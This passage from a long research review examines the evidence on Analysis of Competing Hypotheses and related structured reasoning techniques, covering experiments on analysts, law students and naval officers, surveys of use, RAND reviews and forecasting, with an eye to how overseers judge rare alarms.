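After each batch, participants divided 100 points among the explanations to show how much they believed each one. The researchers then measured the correlation between these points and participants' ratings of the next batch. A correlation of 0 would mean that people's beliefs had no effect on how they read new evidence, and a value near 1 would mean a very strong effect.

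| | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| No experience as an analyst | 0.19 (7 people) | 0.77 (5 people) |
| Experience as an analyst | 0.30 (5 people) | 0.18 (7 people) |

ACH apparently reduced the bias a great deal among people with no analytic experience, but any difference it made among analysts could easily have been due to chance. It also didn't help people change their minds. After all 60 items, average confidence was still highest in the ramming explanation, whether or not people had used ACH.

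The favourable result comes from comparing seven people with five. The researchers had not set out to compare analysts with others, and they called the presence of so many analysts "fortuitous". Their significance test also treats the nine readings from each participant as if they came from nine different people, giving groups of 63 and 45, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

ACH users rated each item of evidence as they read it, while everyone else rated all 60 items at the end, when they had already settled on a view. The researchers found no effect of this delay, but they could test for one only among the experienced analysts, and the benefit had appeared among the other participants.

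The other early experiments are even less useful. Dhami and colleagues describe one in which nine teams of three students all used ACH, so there was no comparison group. Another assigned 27 junior engineers either ACH or one of two techniques not mainly meant for testing hypotheses. In that experiment and the Iowa one, some participants assigned to work without ACH already knew it and may have used it.

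### Fifty analysts and four tribes

The first trial with a reasonable number of working analysts took place at a British intelligence organisation. Fifty analysts, who had been in the job for an average of 14 months, took part during their regular training. Half, chosen at random, took a half-day course in ACH before the task, and the other half took it afterwards.

In the task, a man had been captured in an invented region called Zuma, and the analysts had to judge which of four tribes he belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population: Acanda 5%, Bango 20%, Conda 30% and Dengo 45%. They also had 12 clues about him, such as his age group and the languages he spoke, and the percentage of each tribe that fitted each clue. For example, he was under 40, as were only 10% of the Acanda. He had taken a truth serum, so the analysts did not have to consider whether he was lying. If the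 clues are independent, Bayes' rule gives a 46% probability that he was a Conda, 31% a Dengo, 15% a Bango and 8% an Acanda.

The researchers published the analysts' probability estimates in 2018, and Dhami and colleagues published a study of the same analysts' written working in 2019. Both papers report the same trial, although summaries of the evidence sometimes count it as two.

| Measure | With ACH | Without ACH |
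|---|---|---|
| Average error in the four probabilities | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Sum of the four probabilities (should be 1) | 1.77 | 1.54 |
| Correlation between how useful analysts rated the clues and how useful they were | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| Named the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Used the base rates | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

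The error in the first row is the average distance between an analyst's probability for a tribe and the correct probability. ACH users did slightly worse, but a difference of that size could well be due to chance. Both groups did badly. Random numbers would have given an error of 0.33, and a blind guess would have picked the right tribe one time in four.

An analyst who ignored all 12 clues and copied the tribes' shares of the population would have had an error of 0.095, less than half of either group's error. Most ACH users left these shares out of their reasoning. ACH does not require analysts to use them, but such a large gap between the groups after half a day's training is striking.

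The one thing ACH did improve was analysts' judgment of which clues were useful, and the improvement was large. This makes sense, because filling in a row of the matrix forces the analyst to ask whether a clue separates the tribes or fits them all. But better judgment of the clues does not seem to have improved ACH users' probability estimates. Among analysts without ACH, those who judged the clues better also gave more accurate probabilities, but there was almost no such link among ACH users. One possible reason is that ACH takes analysts through the evidence one item at a time, then gives them only a crude way to combine it. The researchers had not expected this result, and it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

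Judging by their written working, just 5 of the 25 trained analysts followed ACH's central rule, which is to count only the evidence against each explanation. Nineteen added up the evidence on both sides, which is closer to what Bayes' rule requires. Ten never checked how much their conclusion depended on a few pieces of evidence, and seven didn't name any future signs that might change it. Only one applied the consistency ratings the same way throughout.

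The trial therefore tested a half-learned version of ACH, but that is probably the version most organisations get. Dhami and colleagues cite an earlier study in which US Army intelligence officers resisted using ACH even after training and repeated instruction. They also point out that the British Ministry of Defence's handbook uses the name ACH for a different procedure from Heuer's, in which analysts score how likely the evidence would be under each hypothesis and add up the scores. The rule that analysts in the trial most often ignored is also the one with the weakest basis in probability theory, so it is hard to see why following it would have improved their answers.

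Fourteen of the 25 untrained analysts in the comparison group drew a matrix laid out like Heuer's without being told to. The trial therefore compared Heuer's structure with whatever structure analysts invent for themselves, and it provides little evidence about how ACH would compare with a snap judgment.

### Doubtful sources and repeated evidence

In Zuma, the analysts could trust everything they read. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, used evidence more like what police and intelligence services receive. They recruited 227 Canadian graduates online and asked them to judge, in six graffiti cases, whether the suspect was a gang member or a street artist.

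In one case, a background check made it "likely" that the suspect was a street artist. An informant graded F3 on the NATO scale (reliability cannot be judged, information possibly true) agreed, but a second informant, with the top grade of A1, said the suspect was a gang member. Before seeing any cases, participants had put their own numbers on "likely", "A1" and the other terms, so the researchers could use those numbers to work out what each person should conclude. Because the cases had no right answers, the trial measured whether people's judgments were consistent with one another and with Bayes' rule, not whether they were correct.

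ACH did not help on any of these measures. People who used it were no closer to Bayes' rule, and their probabilities for the two explanations still added up to more than one. They were also no more likely to name the explanation they had just rated as more probable. The six cases formed three pairs, with the same evidence pointing in opposite directions within each pair, so a consistent person would give mirror-image answers. ACH users' answers differed from the mirror image by 0.22 on average, against 0.18 for the others, a difference just short of significance. Both groups were much too cautious. By their own numbers, the evidence should have moved them 33 percentage points away from 50-50, but it moved them only 13.

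Karvetski and Mandel also looked at how ACH users treated worthless evidence. If a participant thinks an informant is as likely to be wrong as right, the informant's claim has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should count for nothing. In their matrices, ACH users gave such claims about 30% of the weight they gave claims from a perfectly reliable source. At that rate, three informants of unknown reliability could cancel out one who is completely reliable. People without ACH may well have made the same mistake, but the researchers did not collect the ratings that would have shown it.

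Karvetski and Mandel summarise another experiment from 2020 in which repeated evidence caused similar trouble. People using ACH tended to treat two clues that always occurred together as separate evidence, and they double-counted even more when the researchers made the overlap more obvious. Valtorta and colleagues had found this fault in a theoretical analysis of the matrix, and the experiment suggests that people do not correct for it on their own. Participants gave probabilities before and after using ACH. The later ones were less consistent, and no more accurate than those of a comparison group.

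Martha Whitesmith ran a more traditional test of ACH in 2019, looking for particular biases in an intelligence scenario. She used the variant that British intelligence teaches, according to Product on Purpose's *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH)* (2026), an entry in an online library of thinking methods. The variant had no significant effect on confirmation bias, or on the extra influence evidence can have merely because it comes first or last.

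### Law students and expert witnesses

In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, Maegherman, Ask and colleagues (2020) examined whether ACH could help courts decide between rival explanations. They gave 191 law students a criminal case with one main suspect. Some students learned about ACH, and the rest received general information about biases. The students could then ask 6 questions from a list of 24, half about incriminating information and half about exonerating information. The researchers expected students without ACH to seek incriminating information, but both groups preferred the exonerating questions and gave the exonerating evidence more weight, so ACH had no such bias to correct. The students also did not apply ACH properly, and only about a third of the ACH group reported using the matrix at all.

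Jana Otzipka ran into the same difficulty in a 2025 trial with 222 law students and an ambiguous homicide case. According to Product on Purpose, no confirmation bias appeared, but the students who applied ACH became significantly more confident in their assessments of guilt. Product on Purpose considers a procedure that raises confidence without improving judgment worse than none for high-stakes decisions. Because the case was ambiguous, the trial cannot show that the extra confidence was misplaced. Still, there is an obvious risk that an overseer will trust a conclusion more because it comes with a completed table, even though the trials give little reason to think the table made it more accurate.

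*The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026) reports a later experiment that did produce a bias and then tested whether ACH reduced it. The 159 participants were psychologists and psychology students in Germany who knew how experts assess the credibility of witnesses. Each received a letter and a phone call from whoever had supposedly hired them: the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer, or the court. They then all read the same deliberately ambiguous file on a suspected case of child sexual abuse.

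Participants in the ACH group drew their own evidence from the file, an average of eight or nine items each. They rated it against three explanations: the abuse happened, the accusation was a deliberate lie, or other people's suggestions had shaped the account. The comparison group followed normal German practice, which since a 1999 court ruling has also required experts to rule out alternative explanations, though less formally than ACH does.

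The bias appeared in which evidence people called most important. Those hired by the defence put more emphasis on reasons to doubt the statement than those hired by the alleged victim's lawyer. On a scale from −1 to +1, the gap between the two groups was 0.14 under normal practice and 0.23 with ACH. That difference could easily be chance, but there is no sign that ACH narrowed the gap. ACH also made no significant difference to how credible people found the allegations.

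This was a demanding comparison, because people who already had to consider alternatives had less to gain from ACH. The trial also had fewer than the planned 206 participants, because many volunteers failed the opening questions on basic knowledge. It could probably have detected a moderate benefit but might have missed a small one.

### Turning the matrix on its side

Working analysts may not have much confirmation bias to begin with. In an experiment published in 2024, 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets judged pairs of explanations from matrices that the researchers had filled in. About two-thirds weighed both supporting and contrary evidence. 19% relied only on supporting evidence, which is the mistake ACH is meant to prevent, and 15% relied only on contrary evidence, as ACH prescribes.

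People who weighed the evidence on both sides also paid the most attention to its credibility. When the researchers changed the credibility ratings so that the evidence favored the other explanation, 98% of this group changed their answer, compared with only three of the nine people who looked solely at contrary evidence. Nine people are too few to prove much, but the result doesn't support ACH's counting rule.

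The same researchers tested the layout of the ACH table on 161 university students and staff. One group saw the usual table, another saw it turned on its side so that each explanation had its own row, and a third read the same information as text. People who saw the turned table were the least likely to rely only on supporting evidence. The usual table did not do convincingly better than plain text.

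One possible reason is that people in Western countries read from left to right, so the turned table takes them through all the evidence on one explanation before they start on the next. Heuer had analysts take one item of evidence at a time and work across the explanations. His order may well be better for rating the evidence, as the Zuma analysts' success in judging the clues suggests, but worse for drawing a conclusion from it. If so, an analyst could fill in the matrix in Heuer's order and then read it one explanation at a time. Participants in the layout experiment did not fill in anything, so the experiment cannot show whether this would work.

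A critical review published in 2024 covered six experiments on ACH, reported in seven articles. The two reviewers concluded that ACH as a whole does little or nothing to improve judgment and may even harm it, although parts of the method might be useful. They advised intelligence organisations not to make ACH training or use compulsory. One reviewer had helped to run several of the experiments, including the one on the four tribes, which is a reason for some caution. But Whitesmith, Maegherman's group, and Otzipka and Volbert worked separately from him and also found no benefit.

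### The objection that the tasks are artificial

Intelligence problems rarely come with a list of possible answers and a table of percentages, as the four-tribe task did. Supporters of ACH can argue that the trials leave out the step where it may help most, which is thinking of explanations the analyst would otherwise have missed. They can also argue that ACH is meant for organising a mass of confusing evidence, so it has little to offer when the evidence is already organised.

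Dhami and colleagues anticipate this objection. They see no reason why ACH should help with messy problems when it does not help with a neat one, and they would expect it to do better on their simple task than on real ones. That does not quite follow, because an aid may be more useful on a larger task, as a shopping list is more useful for thirty items than for two. The trials with more realistic evidence are a better test of whether ACH helps.

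There are three controlled trials of analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), and the results are discouraging. The Iowa experiment had 60 items on subjects from mechanics to psychology, with experts contradicting one another, and ACH did not help the experienced analysts. Karvetski and Mandel's graffiti cases had vague wording and sources of mixed quality. Otzipka and Volbert's participants had to pick out the evidence from an ambiguous file. None of these tasks was as rich as a real investigation, but if ACH became more useful as problems got messier, we would expect to see some sign of it by now.

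The point about missing explanations is harder to dismiss, because the researchers supplied the explanations in all three of these trials. The small study of 27 engineers did count the explanations people thought of. ACH users did not consistently think of more than users of the other two techniques, but this is weak evidence either way.

How much this matters depends on the problem. Petrov did not need a technique to know that an alarm could be real or false, but an overseer investigating a large overnight file transfer might need one. Someone who thinks only of a thief or a faulty monitor will not check whether the company had scheduled a backup. The part of ACH that is easiest to defend is therefore probably its first step, listing the possible explanations, though the trials give no direct evidence that this step works.

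None of the trials resembles the work of an overseer who handles alarms. The smallest base rate in Zuma was 5%, whereas perhaps one alarm in a thousand is a real event. Neglecting the base rate would therefore do far more harm in practice than it did in the trial. The researchers did not measure how many real events people dismissed or how many false alarms they accepted. No participant had to judge the output of an AI system.

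The trials also did not test deliberate forgery. The Zuma analysts had their truth serum, and Karvetski and Mandel told participants to assume that the informants had not spoken to one another. A deliberate lie was one of the explanations in the German abuse case, but the case had no correct answer, so we can't tell whether ACH made liars easier to spot. Nobody worked under time pressure either. The Zuma task took a morning or an afternoon, and the Iowa task took up to two hours. Dhami and colleagues list time pressure and intentionally misleading data among the features of real analysis that their task left out.

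### What did improve people's judgments

Training in Bayesian reasoning has given better results than training in ACH, though on a narrow measure. In a study reported in 2015, David Mandel gave intelligence analysts eight problems with two possible answers each. They stated the probability of each answer and then chose one. Only 53% of them always chose the answer they had just called more probable. Karvetski and Mandel report that this rose to 83% after brief training.

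The training used "natural sampling trees", which replace percentages with counts of cases, such as 100 real alarms and 99,900 false ones. The base rate is very hard to leave out because it is the first branch of the tree. But the 83% shows only that people's choices matched their stated probabilities, which can happen even when both are wrong.

Some simpler methods target confirmation bias directly. Dhami and colleagues cite a 1984 experiment in which people became less dismissive of unwelcome evidence after imagining how they would have reacted if it had pointed the other way. They also cite a computer game with practice and personal feedback that reduced the bias for at least two months after a single session. But Otzipka and Volbert describe experiments in which researchers asked mock expert witnesses to consider the information for and against a statement, or gave them alternative scenarios.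 Neither method reduced the witnesses' bias towards the side that had hired them.

The largest gains in accuracy in the Zuma trial came from arithmetic that the researchers did after the analysts had finished. The analysts' probabilities for the four tribes added up to far more than 1, when they should have added up to exactly 1. For example, if an analyst gave 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the total would be 1.2. Subtracting 0.05 from each gives 0.15, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.25, the nearest set of numbers that adds up to 1. Across all 50 analysts, this correction cut the average error by 35%, from 0.23 to 0.15. It also removed nearly all of the difference between analysts who had used ACH and those who had not. Dividing each number by the total instead worked slightly better, with an error of 0.13.

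The researchers then averaged the corrected probabilities of all 50 analysts, and the error fell to 0.09, 61% below its original level. Most of the improvement came from combining just two or three analysts' probabilities, so even a small team could benefit.

These percentages are less impressive than they look, because the same arithmetic also improves random answers. Correcting random numbers so that they added up to one cut their error from 0.33 to 0.21, or by 36%, about as much as it helped the analysts. Averaging many of these corrected answers would give about 25% for each tribe, with an error of 0.135, which is 59% less than the original 0.33. A large part of the gain therefore comes from removing extreme answers, which an overseer could also do by averaging guesses from people who know nothing about the case.

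The order of the tribes is a better test of whether averaging reveals real knowledge. As the researchers averaged more analysts' answers, the resulting ranking of the tribes from most to least likely became more accurate, while averaging random answers produced no such improvement. Individual analysts evidently knew a little about which tribe was more likely, but their separate mistakes had hidden it. Even so, the corrected average of all 50 analysts was barely closer to the true probabilities than the population shares they were given at the start.

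## Surveys of analysts and reviews of finished intelligence

Some people in the trials did not use ACH even though researchers had told them to. Analysts have more freedom to skip a technique in their ordinary work, so its value depends partly on whether they use it. For his doctoral dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, Stephen Coulthart asked 80 analysts at an American intelligence agency about their use of structured techniques. One in three said they never used them, although Congress had in 2004 required agencies to carry out alternative analysis.

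### Who uses the techniques

Analysts were more likely to use the techniques if they had training in them or thought them valuable. Coulthart measured these links with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no link) to 1 (a perfect link), and found values of 0.41 for training and 0.23 for perceived value.

The link with training is very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.001). The evidence for a link with perceived value is weaker (p = 0.049). Coulthart tested at least three factors, and a common correction for three tests requires a p-value below about 0.017. The direction of causation is also unclear. Training may persuade analysts to use the techniques, or offices that already favor the techniques may send more people for training.

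Training alone is evidently not enough to get analysts to use the techniques. Eleven analysts from the European Union's intelligence centre answered a similar questionnaire, and they made little use of the techniques even though most had some training in them. Coulthart and two colleagues later surveyed a small sample at a US fusion centre, an office where different agencies pool information about threats. Coulthart concluded that most analysts think the techniques are useful, "just not for them".

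### What the answers show about deadlines

Coulthart found no significant link between time pressure and use of the techniques (p = 0.74). If there were no link, chance would produce an apparent link at least this strong in about three out of four surveys like his.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds. In a sample of 80, even a link as strong as the one with perceived value would reach significance only about half the time. If nearly everyone at the agency was busy, there may also have been too few less busy analysts for a comparison. An analyst may also use ACH for a long paper but skip it for a note due the same evening, and a general question about workload and habits would miss that difference between tasks.

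Analysts who know their employer expects them to use the techniques may also exaggerate their use in self-reports, so the true share of non-users may be higher than one in three.

Artner and colleagues got a different result when they interviewed managers and specialists in analytic methods for the research organisation RAND in 2014. Almost all said that many analysts found the techniques too time consuming, especially for short-deadline work. Advocates replied that using a technique early can save time later, when colleagues have to edit and agree the text.

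The two findings can both be true. Analysts who don't think the techniques are worth using may cite lack of time because it is a respectable reason, while those who value the techniques may find time for them. But neither the survey nor the interviews can show how well a technique works when analysts hurry, because nobody checked whether their judgments were right. To measure that, researchers have to set the deadline themselves and use problems with known answers.

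### A favourable review and its critics

Coulthart also did a systematic review, which gathers and grades research by fixed rules, to find out which of 12 core techniques work. From a random sample of more than 2,000 studies, he concluded that three of them had moderate to strong evidence behind them: ACH, brainstorming and devil's advocacy, in which someone argues against the prevailing view.

In a 2017 article he went further, writing that ACH "had a highly credible evidence base". Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) called his conclusion unwarranted in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, which first reported the four-tribes trial. The experiments available to him were small, and some had no comparison group or an unsuitable one. Almost none measured the accuracy of people's judgments. They measured confirmation bias instead, which can fall without judgments becoming more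 accurate. Even the results on bias were mixed, as in the battleship experiment.

Mandel and his co-authors were not neutral, since they had just run a trial in which ACH did badly, but their objections hold up when checked against the original experiments. The larger trials found no benefit, and most of them came out after Coulthart's article.

His own review also gives a reason to doubt ACH. ACH's central rule is to count the evidence against a hypothesis, but one of the review's main findings was that weighing evidence seems to matter more than looking for evidence against a hypothesis. His small experiment with 21 graduate students pointed the same way. He also found that working face to face makes people less creative, which qualifies the verdict on brainstorming. An overseer who wants a long list of possible explanations for an alarm would probably do better to have colleagues write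 their own lists first and then pool them.

Researchers disagree about devil's advocacy too. Artner and colleagues cite academic studies in which it did not necessarily make people re-examine their assumptions and sometimes made them more confident in the view they already preferred.

The US government's 2009 handbook made a stronger claim for ACH than Coulthart did. Mandel and colleagues point out that it said ACH had proved highly effective with large amounts of data, but cited no evidence.

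### RAND's reading of 63 intelligence products

Another way to judge the techniques is to read what analysts produce with them. In a 2016 RAND pilot study, Artner and colleagues read three sets of finished intelligence, meaning papers that agencies had completed and sent to government readers.

| Papers | Read | Visibly used a structured technique |
|---|---|---|
| CIA intelligence assessments, two weeks of July 2014 | 29 | 6 |
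| National Intelligence Council products, July 2014 | 14 | 4 |
| Defense Intelligence Agency and CIA papers on four issues, 2013 | 20 | 8 |
| Total | 63 | 18 |

The overall share of 29% probably exaggerates how common the techniques were. The researchers picked the CIA's longest type of current report because they expected to find the techniques there, and they left out the Council's short memos.

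The reviewers judged the papers against the intelligence community's official standards, which ask, for example, whether a paper describes the quality of its sources, separates assumptions from conclusions, argues logically and considers alternatives. Papers that used the techniques and papers that didn't both met the standards unevenly but generally well. Papers that used them were somewhat better at arguing logically and separating assumptions from conclusions. They were most clearly better at considering alternatives, covering a broader range of possible outcomes and of consequences for the United States. Papers that didn't use the techniques mostly described one future, in which present trends continued.

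One CIA paper benefited from a technique for checking assumptions. Its writers identified four assumptions behind a widely shared judgment, weighed the evidence for and against each, asked what would follow if it were wrong, and looked for signs that it was no longer true. A National Intelligence Council memo relied on a crucial assumption that the RAND researchers thought was open to challenge, and they believed a similar check would have improved the memo.

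The comparison is partly circular. Ten of the 18 papers used alternative scenarios, a technique that consists of describing several futures, so they could be expected to cover more outcomes than papers written without it. The readers also had to identify which papers used a technique, and knowing this may have influenced their other judgments.

### Breadth, accuracy and choice

The RAND team left two official standards, consistency over time and accuracy, out of its review. It could not judge consistency from so few papers written over such a short period. To score accuracy, a reader has to know the right answer, and a poorly designed scoring system rewards analysts who stick to easy questions.

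Covering more outcomes does not make a paper more accurate. Suppose the existing government survives in 80 of 100 countries that analysts study. Analysts who always predict survival are right 80 times. Those who always describe survival and three kinds of upheaval will usually have mentioned whatever happens, but if they treat the four as equally likely, they give survival a probability of 25% instead of 80%. The longer list can still be very useful to a government preparing for trouble, which is mainly why the RAND researchers valued it.

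Artner and colleagues cite two experiments, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock described in 2005, in which developing scenarios made people's predictions less accurate. Heuer and Pherson answered that intelligence agencies use scenarios to show policymakers what they may face, not to predict what will happen. That is a fair defence, but it implies that considering a wide range of possibilities and predicting accurately are separate aims.

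The analysts who used the techniques may also have had more time, more training or a more demanding manager than those who did not, and any of these could have made their papers broader. The subject matters too. One CIA paper answered a specific request from senior policymakers, and many of the papers using techniques dealt with strategic questions so large that readers would have distrusted a single forecast. Such questions give an analyst good reason both to use a technique and to discuss several outcomes, so the two would appear together even if the technique had no effect.

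Analysts may have used a technique in some of the other 45 papers without mentioning it. The researchers thought this unlikely in most of the CIA papers, since nearly all had a note on how the analysts had done the work. If it did happen, the real difference between using a technique and not using one could be larger or smaller than it appeared in the pilot.

The pilot's largest limitation for someone judging alarms is that all 18 papers were mainly about what might happen in the future. None used a technique to settle a factual question about the past or present, as an overseer must do after an alarm, and none visibly used ACH. The pilot is therefore weak evidence that structured techniques help people think of more possibilities, and it provides no evidence that they help people tell a real event from a false alarm.

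Artner and colleagues suggested a way to test whether a technique makes analysts more accurate. A researcher could pick a question that analysts had to answer without firm knowledge and that later events settled, such as the properties of a secret foreign weapon that later appeared in battle. The researcher could then check whether analysts who had used the technique were right more often than those who hadn't.

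### What official advisers asked for

The National Research Council had asked for much more in 2011. Its committee noted that the agencies had adopted structured techniques, and even installed some on their computers, without evaluating them systematically. It saw theoretical reasons to expect the techniques both to improve analysis and to interfere with it, and thought only testing could show which effect was larger.

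The National Research Council committee cited right-heart catheterisation, in which doctors pass a tube into the heart to take measurements, as a cautionary example. The procedure had become routine before researchers evaluated it rigorously and found that it increased death rates. The committee also pointed to weather forecasters and expert bridge players, whose confidence tends to match how often they are right. They get a great deal of prompt, clear feedback, which intelligence analysts usually lack.

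The committee therefore wanted the Director of National Intelligence to have every method tested. In each product, analysts would record their method and background and state their forecasts as numerical probabilities. The agencies would keep these records in a database and compare the forecasts with what happened. The committee also proposed an "Analytical Olympics", a contest to find which analysts and methods gave the best-calibrated probabilities. Probabilities are well calibrated if, for example, events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

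The committee expected resistance, because an agency's critics can also use the evidence it collects to learn. It recommended that the Director sponsor the work and use the results for feedback rather than to assign blame. Part of the Canadian intelligence community had already started giving analysts feedback on their judgments. Mandel told the committee that simple training there had brought significant improvement with little disruption.

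American agencies have acted on parts of this advice. They have funded forecasting research, including a large tournament, and run an internal prediction market, in which analysts trade on whether an event will happen and the price serves as an estimate of its probability. The National Research Council had recommended evaluating such markets.

Agencies did much less to evaluate the techniques themselves. In 2014, Artner and colleagues at RAND found that none of the agencies whose staff they interviewed routinely measured how often analysts used the techniques or what difference they made. Official graders reviewed samples of finished papers but did not examine the techniques' effect or try to assess the papers' accuracy. The RAND team recommended larger reviews, a survey across the agencies, and controlled experiments. They wanted the experiments to test groups of analysts because agencies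 intend the techniques for groups and most experiments had tested individuals. Stephen Artner said in 2022 that the intelligence community had not funded a continuation of the RAND pilot.

Heuer had not pressed for tests of ACH. In 2010 he wrote that common sense was enough to justify its main steps, and that he would be inclined to ignore an experiment that did not reproduce exactly how the agencies use it. His demand for realism was reasonable, but only the agencies could fully meet it. They may have run secret evaluations, but outsiders still have little evidence beyond the RAND pilot.

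### Joining the techniques to scored forecasts

A more recent RAND paper offers a way to collect some of the missing evidence, though its main aim is to improve analysts' judgments about the future. Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026), in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, argue that analysts should supplement their structured techniques with forecasting methods, such as carefully designed questions and explicit probabilities. The existing techniques include scenario planning and red teaming (arguing from an adversary's point of view).

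The combination would address a fault that the pilot found in scenario papers, whose warning signs were sometimes too general to detect. An analyst could replace "growing unrest", for example, with the question of whether the government will declare a state of emergency before 1 June, and estimate the probability.

Anyone can then score the answer. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. After a few hundred questions, an agency could compare the scores of teams that used a technique with those of teams that did not.

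A further study would need to assign teams to the technique at random, or it would have the same self-selection problem as the pilot. Self-selection also complicates the evidence on the US intelligence community's prediction market. Stastny and Lehner reported in 2018 that the market had been more accurate than traditional intelligence reports. Mandel was sceptical in a 2019 commentary, *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*, because the market's forecasters were volunteers who may simply have been better at forecasting, and because they got clear feedback on their results.

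Overseers' judgments of alarms for rare events are harder to score fairly. If one alarm in 1,000 is real, an overseer who gives every alarm a probability of zero gets an average Brier score of 0.001, which is almost perfect, but misses the one real event. An agency that scored its overseers would have to look separately at how they handled real events, and might wait years to see enough of them.

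## Experiments under time pressure and with AI advice

An overseer could hardly fill in an ACH matrix in the ten minutes that Petrov had, and none of the ACH trials set a deadline that short. In *Critical Thinking Skills in Tactical Decision Making*, Cohen, Freeman and Thompson (1998) describe a method they taught to US naval officers, who may have only minutes to judge whether an approaching aircraft is about to attack their ship. More recent experiments have given people a time limit and advice from an AI that is sometimes wrong.

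### A check for naval officers

The method came from interviews about nine incidents in which officers had to decide whether to fire on a radar contact of unknown intent. Less experienced officers tended to look only at the contact's speed, height, distance and heading. More experienced officers tried to build a complete story of the attack, then looked for places where it stopped making sense.

Cohen and colleagues turned this into four steps: story, test, evaluate and plan. The officer assumes that the contact is hostile and works out what must already have happened, what should be happening now and what should come next. A full story covers the attacker's motive, why it chose this ship and this type of aircraft, how it found the ship, and how it will get into position to fire. The officer compares these expected signs with what the crew can observe, tries to explain whatever does not fit,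 and judges whether the explanations are too far-fetched. If they are, the officer tries another story, such as that the contact is a lost friendly aircraft. Meanwhile, the crew prepares in case the preferred story is wrong.

In one incident, an aircraft flew low towards an American cruiser from the direction of Iran and did not respond to electronic requests for identification. Everything suggested an attack except its slow speed, so the officer in charge of air defence tried to think of reasons an attacker would fly slowly. It might be searching for the ship by eye, but then it would fly a search pattern, and it was flying straight. It might already know where the ship was, but it was not heading directly for it. It might be searching by radar, but it was giving off no radar signals. The only explanation left was that it planned to fire blind, which he thought implausible. He held his fire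 and warned the aircraft by pointing the ship's fire-control radar at it. The aircraft immediately identified itself as friendly.

Each of the first three explanations predicted a sign that the officer could look for at once. He could not test the fourth, so he had to judge how plausible it was. The radar warning then produced new evidence by provoking a response, an option Petrov did not have.

The course also included an exercise for finding explanations. Officers imagine that an infallible crystal ball has shown their conclusion to be wrong, even though the observations are accurate, and they have to explain how that could be. They then assume that this explanation is wrong too and find another. The exercise takes a few minutes and serves much the same purpose as the first step of ACH, which is to list the possible explanations.

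Before any of this, the officer applies a "quick test". Thinking longer is worthwhile only if the risk of delay is acceptable, a mistake would be serious, and the situation is unusual. Otherwise the officer should act. Experienced officers were also better at finding extra time. Their juniors assumed that time ran out once the ship was within the official range of the enemy's weapons. The experienced officers asked at what range this enemy had fired in the past, and what it would have to do before firing, such as change altitude.

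### Stories and probabilities

Cohen and colleagues argue that Bayesian probability suits this work badly because it requires a full list of hypotheses at the start, and because an answer such as "70% hostile" does not give the officer a situation to picture or plan for. But judging how far-fetched a story is means roughly estimating its probability.

In another incident, in the Gulf of Sidra off Libya, a military aircraft appeared at close range, did not answer radio warnings and began to circle. One officer thought it was an attacker whose radar had failed. His captain thought it was a friendly aircraft with a broken radio, badly flying the triangular manoeuvre that returning pilots used as a signal. Suppose that 2% of attackers have a failed radar and 2% of friendly aircraft have a broken radio. Suppose also that an attacker without radar would circle in plain view 5% of the time, and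 that a friendly pilot without a radio would fly the triangle that badly 20% of the time. The probability of what the crew saw is then 0.1% if the aircraft was an attacker and 0.4% if it was friendly, so the odds of an attack fall to a quarter of what they were. The captain correctly judged the aircraft to be friendly, but kept his weapons ready in case he was wrong.

Comparing the stories alone would ignore the base rate, as ACH does. Asking about motive partly accounts for it. In several incidents, officers doubted that a contact was hostile because they had no intelligence of a planned attack.

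The method's main danger is that a determined officer can explain away anything. Cohen and colleagues compare explaining away each piece of conflicting evidence to stretching a spring, which eventually snaps back. This is sensible advice, but the officer still has to decide when the explanations have become too strained.

### What the naval experiments measured

Cohen and colleagues tested the course twice. At a naval school in Newport, Rhode Island, 40 officers took a 90-minute version, while a comparison group of 20 did psychological tests, heard a lecture and discussed their work. At the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California, 35 officers, about half of them from the Navy, took a four-hour version, with no comparison group. Everyone worked through one simulated scenario beforehand and another afterward. The software paused each scenario three times so that officers could answer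 written questions about one contact.

| Measure | Newport: trained and untrained officers | Monterey: before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Items of conflicting evidence found per pause | 1.4 and 0.9 | 1.6 and 2.6 |
| Possible intentions listed per pause | 3.6 and 3.3 | 2.7 and 3.8 |
| Agreed with the expert, in the scenario where training helped | 77% and 43% | 60% and 81% |
| Agreed with the expert, in the other scenario | no effect of training | no effect of training |

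The training fairly clearly helped officers find evidence against a given view. The small difference at Newport in the number of intentions officers listed could be due to chance. At Monterey, officers may have improved partly because they were getting used to the simulator, which was new to many of them.

The results for accuracy are weaker. The expert was a single retired naval officer who had also designed the scenarios. Agreement with him improved in only one of the two scenarios in each experiment, and at Monterey the gain was statistically significant at only one of the three pauses.

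In the Newport scenario where training helped, a contact approached during what might have been a sea rescue or a cover for an attack. Untrained officers more often judged the contact hostile, while trained officers, like the expert, leaned towards a rescue. The training seems to have reduced false positives, but the result would be the same if it had simply made officers more willing to believe that contacts were harmless. Cohen and colleagues do not report how often trained officers dismissed a real attack.

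Of the methods in this report, this one comes closest to a plausibility check designed to be done in minutes. But the experiments did not test it at that speed, because the simulation stopped while officers wrote their answers. The questions also asked directly for conflicting evidence and alternatives, so the results show what officers could do when prompted, not whether they would remember to do it as an aircraft approached. Nobody checked whether the quick test led officers to stop thinking at the right moment. The evidence is also nearly three decades old and comes from the company that developed the course.

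### The Army trial

The same company tested a related course for the US Army. Cohen, Freeman and colleagues (1996), in *Training Critical Thinking Skills for Battlefield Situation Assessment*, analysed results from 37 officers. The 29 at Fort Lewis took 90 minutes of training built around the crystal ball, and the 8 at Fort Riley were the comparison group. Any difference between the bases could therefore have affected the results.

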